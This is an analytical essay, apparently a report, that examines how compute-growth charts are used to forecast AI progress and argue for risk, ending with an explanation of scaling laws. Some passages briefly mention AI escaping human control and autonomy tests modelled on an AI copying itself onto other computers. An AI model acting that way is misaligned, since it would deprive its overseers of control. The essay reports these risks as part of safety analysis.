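School age is not a measured scale. The age assigned to each model could be moved by a few years without contradicting anything the model did, and people don't gain ability at a constant rate as they age. If a preschooler is 4, an elementary schooler 9 and a high-schooler 17, then GPT-2 to GPT-3 is 5 years for about 2 OOMs, and GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 8 years for between 2.5 and 4 OOMs. That is reasonably close to a straight line, and extending it by another 13 years gives a 30-year-old, who might well have a PhD. But the step from smart high-schooler to working researcher may require different abilities from the earlier steps, such as learning on the job and noticing one's own mistakes. GPT-4 beat most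 high-schoolers on exams but couldn't learn a new job over a summer, which many high-schoolers can do.

Aschenbrenner answered part of this objection with test scores. Models went from about 5% on MATH in 2021 to 50% within a year and over 90% by 2024, although the people who made the test had expected that scaling alone would be impractical. These scores show real and surprisingly fast improvement, but not how many more OOMs it would take to reach an automated researcher. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would be a better vertical axis because other people can reproduce it, though a ten-point gain near the top needn't mean the same as one near the bottom.

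Equal steps in compute also don't have to produce equal steps in ability. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) accepts that AI has improved remarkably but argues that the scaling laws imply extremely poor returns, which developers made up for by scaling their resources explosively. Those laws describe how well a model predicts text, which isn't what most people want from it. Aschenbrenner addressed this point in a footnote, writing that performance on useful tasks also improves consistently with scale and giving the example of coding problems over 6 OOMs of compute. He added, "It's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph."

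That reply is only partly convincing. Researchers can often find a measure that puts their results on a straight line once they have the results, but forecasters need to know the right measure beforehand. In 2024, nobody had one for a job that combines many skills, such as AI research.

The ability scale rests on only three models, all from one company. Aschenbrenner's footnotes point to a trend in effective compute over more than 15 OOMs, which is much stronger evidence, but that trend is about prediction error, and the school ages still come from the three models. He also argued that after a decade of steady algorithmic gains, the burden of proof was on people who expected them to stop. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but trends in technology can end without any warning in the data. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because the drawbacks of further increases outweighed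 the benefits, and airliners stopped getting faster for similar reasons.

For a while, model scaling seemed to be faltering. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recounted three news reports, published in quick succession, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next generation of models. Until a month earlier, they wrote, most of the industry had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future.

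### Compute and ability since GPT-4

At 0.5 OOMs a year from GPT-4, the largest training run would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. The New York Times figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is close to that, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, or 1.7 OOMs above GPT-4. A model trained with twice Astra's compute would meet the forecast of 2 OOMs above GPT-4 by the end of 2027. Reaching 3 OOMs would take about twenty times Astra's compute, which looks out of reach in the time left. The world's stock of AI chips has also grown at close to the trend rate of 0.5 OOMs a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts its growth since 2022 at 3.3× a year, or just over 0.5 OOMs.

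Other leading models used far less. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than five times GPT-4's compute, or under 0.7 OOMs. On Aschenbrenner's trend, the largest runs would have passed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish wrote only "most", so Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, some of the best models of 2026 would sit well below Grok 4, from 2025, on a chart of physical compute.

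This fits the text of Aschenbrenner's chapter quite well, since he thought people had dramatically underrated algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who likewise attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute rather than more of it. But using effective compute as an axis has the same circularity problem as Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores. Researchers usually infer the algorithmic part from how well a model performs, so effective compute will always seem to explain ability.

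Data that the labs released in late 2026 allow a better test. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. A lower loss means a better base model, so loss roughly tracks what Aschenbrenner's graphic was about. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, sets the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of overall ability.

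| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the best base model of the four and scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so a better base model helped. But o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, and o3 scores higher still, mostly because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. In these examples, factors missing from the chart raised ability more than the ones it included.

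Aschenbrenner anticipated something like o1 three months before OpenAI released it. He wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach models to plan and correct their own errors. This was one of the best predictions in the chapter, but it can't be inferred from the chapter's main graph.

### How the forecast is doing

Reviews of the forecast have been mostly favourable. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), lists predictions from the whole series that have come true, including that AI would outperform even PhDs at intellectual tasks and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget. A scorecard from mid-2026, also titled *Situational Awareness*, grades three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Its writer estimated that AI had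 generated over 30% of the text. Claude did the substantive analysis for an earlier review, *How did Leopold do?* Neither review is a very independent check on a forecast about AI, though the grades seem reasonable.

The prediction that clearly failed was in the first chapter, where Aschenbrenner expected open models to have a much harder time competing once the labs kept their best ideas secret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The leading closed models have also advanced quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

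People who expected slower progress have done worse than Aschenbrenner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd's own description of where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 was also too cautious. Expecting progress to continue at its recent pace would have beaten most expert judgement over this period, which is a point in favour of Aschenbrenner's general approach.

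Aschenbrenner's central prediction, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027, still has a year left. The most relevant recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. This is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's, so his prediction will be correct if such an AI arrives by the end of 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

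The main evidence for this forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They projected a date of July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI had automated, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work. A fuller model, in which automation can speed up further automation, gave a median of February 2027.

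These are also lines on graphs, but they track something much closer to the outcome. The amount of research that AI already does is better evidence of when it will be able to replace researchers than the number of operations used to train it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who changed their forecasts because of the same METR report, and many who remained sceptical.

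The group's forecasts call for some caution because they moved a lot within a year and could move again. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November they estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before that update, even their most aggressive model put the probability of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. They published the update in a hurry and said that it might contain errors.

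### A close forecast does not vindicate the chart

If automated researchers arrive in 2027, Aschenbrenner will deserve a lot of credit for naming the right year three and a half years in advance, when few people took it seriously. But their arrival will be much weaker evidence for the reasoning in his main graphic, which depends on automated AI research requiring about 5 OOMs more base-model effective compute than GPT-4.

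Nobody knows how many of those OOMs the world has covered. Physical compute accounts for at most 1.7 in the known models and under 0.7 in several of the best ones. Algorithms may have added a couple more, but the evidence for that comes largely from the models' abilities, which the graph was meant to predict. Some of the biggest gains came from unhobbling, which the axis doesn't measure. If an automated researcher arrived in 2027, that would therefore be compatible with a threshold at 3 OOMs, at 5, or with no fixed threshold of this kind.

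The AI Futures Project faced the same difficulty with a more careful model. It also used effective compute, and had to decide how much would be enough for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the original version set this threshold using METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The forecasters called this method's weaknesses "huge", partly because nobody knew what task length would correspond to replacing programmers, or whether any finite length would. In August 2026 they added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI was speeding up programmers. Aschenbrenner's school ages serve the same purpose in his argument, with much less support.

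The written argument in Situational Awareness is considerably better than the graphic. It explains why the next models would be agents, why they would think for longer and why data might be the obstacle. Many researchers doubted that scaling alone could produce AGI, and Situational Awareness doesn't claim that it could. But the graphic's straight line makes the forecast seem to follow from scaling base models, even though several of the assumptions that have held up best concern things other than that scaling.

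### Where the dangers come in

All of these graphics are about the speed of AI progress, which bears on when AI might match an expert but not on what would go wrong if it did. The first chapter comes closest to discussing risk in a short preview of the next one, in which millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and so produce superintelligence soon after AGI. That would leave little time to correct mistakes, but the preview doesn't cover what those mistakes would be.

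The later chapters address the danger more directly. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of slides on the series, lists separate chapters on the intelligence explosion, securing the labs, controlling systems smarter than people, and why "the free world must prevail". *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes an argument that the US must win the race to preserve a liberal world order and that its government will end up nationalising AGI research. These arguments need premises about control, espionage or geopolitics that counting OOMs can't provide. In *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, the page that introduces the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that each essay was meant to stand on its own but strongly encouraged people to read them all. Someone who reads only the first will learn a predicted date for AGI but very little about danger.

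Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund, named after the essays, that bets on the growth of AI. Varun reports that it lost about $35 billion in July 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year.

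## Compute growth in testimony, official reports and advocacy since 2023

Five years after Greg Brockman told the House about a 300,000-fold rise in compute, Dario Amodei gave the Senate new growth figures and warned of a specific danger. Since then, compute growth has appeared in an international scientific report, in analysis of competition between countries and in arguments for stopping the development of superhuman AI. These texts mostly rely on the same few estimates but use them for very different purposes. When they name a danger, the evidence for it is nearly always something other than compute growth.

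### Amodei's testimony of July 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told senators that the speed of AI progress was "the single most important thing to understand" about AI. He said he had been one of the first researchers to document the trend, at OpenAI in 2018, but this time he gave no chart. He wrote that the "power or intelligence" of an AI system can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing 2× to 5× a year, while their speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency every year.

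The first two rates together imply that training compute grows 2.8× to 10× a year, a range that includes Epoch AI's later estimate of 4–5×. Better algorithms raise the total to between 5.7× and 20×. Amodei asked the senators to make policy for the technology of two to three years ahead. Although he called the progress predictable, his figures imply combined growth of anywhere from 32× to 8,000× over that period.

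Treating intelligence as the product of chips, speed and algorithms also makes it true by definition that more compute means more intelligence, so nobody has to show that it does. Amodei's only example was that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, and by then chatbots did so frequently.

Amodei argued for the risk step much more carefully. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether language models could help people misuse biology. The researchers found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps in causing biological harm that require knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, giving many more people the technical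 ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei specified who would do the harm, what the model would contribute and roughly when. The weak point of his argument is the extrapolation. The growth rates suggest that later models would be much stronger, and the study suggests that existing ones had begun to help, but he didn't say how much stronger a model would have to be to supply the rest. A comparison of smaller and larger models on the same steps would have helped. He described the findings only in broad terms and offered senators private briefings, which is sensible when the subject is weapons but meant that the public couldn't check the claim.

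His timetable has held up fairly well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and the report adds that it is still hard to tell how much material barriers hold back would-be attackers.

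Amodei drew two policy conclusions from the growth figures. He wanted new models to pass mandatory safety tests during training and before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also wanted the US to secure its supply of chips and keep its lead over other countries. He thought a secure lead would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies.

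Coverage of Amodei's Senate testimony gave more attention to the danger than to the growth rates. Reuters ran the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), and Bloomberg ran *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, highlighted his extrapolation about biological attacks and his call for safety tests. A week after the hearing, Henshall quoted Amodei's remark about speed near the top of his TIME article and included charts, which the testimony had lacked.

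### Situational Awareness and the race with China

Amodei wanted the US to lead partly so that it could be careful. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first the goal. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

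The Commission's argument was about competition. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and benefit economically far into the century. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for the race "threadbare". Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and attributed the proposal to a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

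Five months before the recommendation, Aschenbrenner had argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was likely by 2027 and that the US had to win the race. The resemblance between his essays and the Commission's proposal is weak evidence that he influenced it. The Commission had held its hearing on the subject, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), on 1 February, four months before he published. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also older than the essays. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might set up and secure such a programme, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before it "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto".

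The policy report clearly cites Situational Awareness, but it credits the essays with spreading the idea of a national project, not with counting the orders of magnitude (OOMs). It uses that idea to argue for security, saying that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs and that the stakes of superintelligence are too high to leave them so exposed. The report warns about theft and sabotage while advocating that the US win the race. Ivanka Trump also reposted the essays on social media, which shows that someone close to Donald Trump read them, but not that they changed any policy.

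People who think nobody can control AGI can treat a forecast of AGI by 2027 as a deadline for stopping it, while people who fear that China will build it first can treat the same forecast as a deadline for building it. A compute chart contains no information about whether AGI can be controlled or whether China will build it first, so it can't settle which conclusion is right.

Compute charts have also been used to track the AI race. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, uses Epoch AI's data to chart training compute, training time and dataset size since 2010, and treats all three as "pacing measures". The paper puts growth in training requirements since 2016 at 2.4× to 3.0× a year, with a doubling time of eight to nine months. This is well below Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year. The lower figure uses hardware purchases as a stand-in for compute, so it misses,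 among other things, the effect of longer training runs. Over five years, growth of 2.4× to 3.0× a year multiplies the total by between 80 and 240, compared with about 3,000 for growth of 5× a year.

Investors use these trends more directly. Aschenbrenner's fund bets on the growth his essays describe. Bengio and colleagues report that the steady relationship between compute and performance has informed major investment decisions across the industry. Investors who expect the trend to continue have a reason to buy chips and data centres, and those purchases help sustain it.

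### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most authoritative document to include a compute chart. Governments commissioned the report series after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

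The chart, from Epoch AI, shows the training compute of leading models from 2012 to 2025. According to its caption, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. It appears in a section on what AI might be able to do by 2030, beside the statement that more compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves performance. The chart supports only the first part of that statement, because it doesn't measure performance. The evidence for the rest is in the studies cited for the statement and in other charts, including one of test scores and one of the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

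The report's projections for 2030 are hard to reconcile. The section's summary cites forecasts that compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, with enough energy, chips and data to support it. The main text says the current trend of about 5× a year would mean roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. A technical supplement says existing growth rates imply 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The table converts each projection into a total, using Grok 4 as the starting point for the first two.

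| Projection for 2030 | Implied largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 125 times today's | 6 × 10^28 |
| Roughly 3,000 times today's | 1.5 × 10^30 |
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 |

The highest total is about 25 times the lowest. Growth of 5× a year gives exactly 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the first two figures probably cover different numbers of years. *AI Sovereignty* cites Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP would need a network of data centres, and would be near the top of the paper's main range for such networks. However, the report's supplement estimates that chip production could allow 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, or about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, so chip supply alone wouldn't rule out even the highest projection.

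The figures for algorithms are even less precise. Bengio and colleagues say that algorithmic efficiency has improved by between 2× and 6× a year, and that at the top of that range, developers could get the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But 6× a year comes to about 1,300-fold after only four years. A 100-fold gain over the same period would need about 3.2× a year, close to the middle of the range.

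The text around the chart is much more cautious than these numbers. It describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and states that they predict technical measures, not usefulness or profit. For instance, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as the scaling laws predicted. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies may cut back if revenue doesn't follow.

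The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. It could slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. It could continue like Moore's law, or accelerate like DNA sequencing after 2000. The OECD considered all four plausible. One possible cause of a stall is diminishing returns from larger training runs. In that case, the compute shown on the chart could keep rising for a while after capabilities had levelled off.

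The next chapter makes the case that AI is dangerous, dividing the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The argument is mostly that useful abilities can also be harmful. A system that writes working software can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack. For each risk the report reviews evidence of harm, such as documented scams with cloned voices, or a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. None of this depends on how much compute went into the models, though the compute chart helps readers judge how soon stronger systems might arrive.

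Other reference works treat compute as an industry statistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, for example, covers compute trends in its chapter on research and development, along with patents, talent and data centres.

### Aguirre's case for closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), he went further and argued that nobody should build general-purpose AI that outperforms people. He wanted an indefinite hard limit on the compute used to train a single neural network, and another on how fast the network runs.

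To argue for urgency, he wrote in the text that the compute used in the largest training run had grown 100-million-fold in ten years, to about 10^25 FLOP. That implies a starting point of 10^17 FLOP, a fifth of AlexNet's total, so the multiple is somewhat inflated. A footnote adds that the head of the AI company Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman, expected to train models with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Suleyman later used the same growth to predict abundance. An early footnote cites a chart in Henshall's article, but that chart shows AI's performance on various tasks, not compute.

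For Aguirre, 10^25 FLOP was more than a point on a trend. GPT-4 had used about that much and could match typical people on many intellectual tasks, so he suggested that the number might mark the threshold between human-competitive and superhuman AI. He offered a rough check. Matching the speed at which people process text takes about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is also close to some estimates of the brain's computing power. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds:

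10^16 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The match depends on very rough estimates of the brain's computing power, and a factor of ten either way would remove it. According to another footnote, a kilogram of uranium contains about 10^24 atoms, and there is a big difference between being above and below that number. This illustrates critical mass but is not evidence that AI has a similar threshold.

Aguirre argued that larger models would almost certainly have new and better abilities, even if nobody could say which. His reason was that more training compute had reliably improved models at their training task, such as predicting words, and this had unexpectedly made them better at many other tasks. He also compared a tenfold difference in training to the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old. This comparison is weaker than his main argument, because a child's brain also matures, and 27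 more years of experience aren't simply more of the same data.

Events since then fit Aguirre's cautious predictions better than the idea of a threshold. None of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models was superhuman in every domain. Aguirre also correctly predicted that the first systems past the threshold would be like existing ones, "but much better".

Aguirre's argument that AI is dangerous is the most complete in any campaign text that relies on compute. He listed ten dangers, from mass unemployment to AI-assisted terrorism, then concentrated on loss of control. He argued that companies were competing to build more capable systems, that each success brought in more money and talent, and that AI was starting to help build better AI. He saw nothing in this process that would slow it down, so he expected AI to reach human-expert level and soon far exceed it. At that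 point, he thought, people would almost certainly be unable to control it. His argument rests mainly on this last claim, which depends on how hard it is to control a mind much more capable than one's own. The compute figures give a sense of how close the danger is, and they give governments something to limit.

In a longer version from 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre relied less on compute. He described it as only part of what drives progress, and estimated how AI was most likely to reach human level in each ability it still lacked. He thought scaling up existing techniques was the most likely route for reasoning (95%), self-reference (70%) and originality (50%). For most of the others, including planning and acting as an agent, he expected developers to succeed by combining existing techniques. He gave scaling alone only a 10% chance of producing human-level planning. If those estimates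 are right, a chart of training compute leaves out much of what he was warning about.

### The Globaia dashboard

Globaia, which produces data visualisations about global change, has built an online dashboard on AI that includes a compute chart. The introduction cites fivefold annual growth in compute as its first piece of evidence that "capability is compounding", which assumes that more compute brings more capability. The compute chart comes later, after several charts of what AI can do, including one of Epoch AI's capabilities index and one of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

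Globaia, which titles its compute chart "The Engine Room", calls training compute "a proxy for ambition" and concludes from its growth that AI has become an industrial undertaking with a planetary footprint. This is a reasonable use of an input chart, because compute requires electricity, water and minerals however well the resulting model performs. This concern about resources has little to do with AI escaping human control.

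The figures accompanying the chart are inconsistent. Growth of 5× a year since 2020 would mean that compute doubled roughly every five months, but the caption gives a doubling time of nine months, which is only 2.5× a year. The caption also puts the rise in compute since 2020 at more than 10,000-fold, but a nine-month doubling time would have produced a rise of about 500-fold by November 2026. The actual increase from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra was about 3,000-fold.

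The long version, Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, opens with eight headline numbers, none of which is compute growth. The closest is the $388 million cost of training one model. The others include falling benchmarks, more than 14,000 recorded AI incidents and the odds of disaster that AI researchers give in surveys. The case for danger is based on a map of 53 ways AI could cause harm, each marked as demonstrated in practice, observed in research or early use, or only projected.

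### How the texts use compute

The table compares the four texts that make the fullest use of compute growth.

| Text | How compute growth appears | What it supports | Capability step | Risk step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Growth rates for chips and algorithms | Planning for AI two to three years ahead | Mostly assumed | Argued from a study of biological misuse |
| Bengio and colleagues | Chart, 2012–2025 | Forecasts of capability to 2030 | Argued, with caveats | Argued in a separate chapter |
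| Aguirre | A 100-million-fold rise | Urgency, and a limit on compute | Argued | Argued, mainly from loss of control |
| Globaia | Chart since 2010 | AI's industrial scale and footprint | Assumed | Argued from 53 ways AI could cause harm |

All four argue that AI poses a danger, which OpenAI's 2018 post did not. The two by Amodei and Aguirre argue most directly from compute growth to danger, using a few numbers in the text instead of a chart. The other two print a compute chart, but use it for forecasting or to show AI's physical scale, and make the case for danger elsewhere.

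Some of the strongest warnings use evidence other than compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, also publishes the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first figure in the *Trends Report* shows how well models perform on cyberattack, autonomy, and chemistry and biology tasks. In 2023 models could manage apprentice-level cyber tasks, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. Some of the autonomy tasks are simplified versions of an AI copying itself onto other computers. Readers still have to judge how far a test resembles a real attack, but the test results are much more direct evidence of danger than compute is.

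The AI Futures Project also calls for a pause based on other evidence. According to Globaia, its forecasters say that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because no company is on track to keep such a system aligned with human intentions. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, so the compute chart alone would not have shown the speed-up.

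## Why more training compute makes models more capable

Most people who showed compute curves to the public assumed that more compute makes models more capable. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. More compute reliably improved the predictions. It is harder to say which abilities come with better prediction, and since 2024 much of the improvement in AI has come from other sources.

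### The first scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. The logarithm step gives 0 for a token that the model was certain of, 0.69 for one it gave a 50% chance, and 2.3 for one it gave a 10% chance.

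Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute when the other two weren't limiting factors. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. With their compute exponent of 0.050, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

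The design of the model mattered little. The ratio of a network's width to its depth could change 40-fold while the loss changed by only a few percent. A developer with a larger budget could therefore expect a better model without inventing anything, which partly explains why companies began to spend so much. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end, but noted that it eventually had to, since loss can't fall below zero.

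### The 2022 formula

A developer with ten times as much compute can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as big and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the fact that the earlier experiments used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

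DeepMind's researchers tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to virology, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

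Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. They put A at 406.4 and α at 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. They put B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

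Epoch AI estimates the dots on its chart with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. More compute can reduce only the last two terms of the loss formula, which together are the reducible error.

The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to an imaginary successor with ten times the compute, divided equally between size and data.

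| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Error from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Reducible error | 0.247 | 0.175 |
| Total loss, with E | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times more compute cuts the reducible error by 29%, or by 30% with the split that minimises error under the formula. With that split, reducible error is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.154), and 10^(−0.154) is 0.70. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, so halving the reducible error takes about 90 times more compute. At the 5× annual growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, developers would remove about 22% of the remaining reducible error each year.

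These gains look small when converted into probabilities. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14%, and a loss of 1.86 raises that to between 15% and 16%. A perfect predictor would reach only 18%. Whether such a change matters depends on which tokens the model now predicts better, and the formula doesn't show that.

### How well the formula has held up

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. When they refitted the formula, they got E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original constants differed because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifted the data term by about 13%, and because their fitting software had stopped before it found the best answer.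 The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches DeepMind's own choice for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

With the new constants, ten times more compute removes about 34% of the reducible error. But there is less of that error to remove, because Chinchilla's loss is now only 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 before. The correction doesn't change the overall picture, but it shows how uncertain the floor is, even for one of the best-studied scaling laws.

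Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the 2022 formula to low-compute runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Grok 4 used about 170,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' main sets of experiments, so nobody should expect the formula to predict its loss accurately.

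The formula also assumes that developers use their compute in the way that lowers loss most, and many don't. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. This wastes training compute by that rule, but it saves money on every answer because small models are cheaper to run. Two models at the same height on a compute chart can therefore have quite different losses.

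### From prediction to abilities

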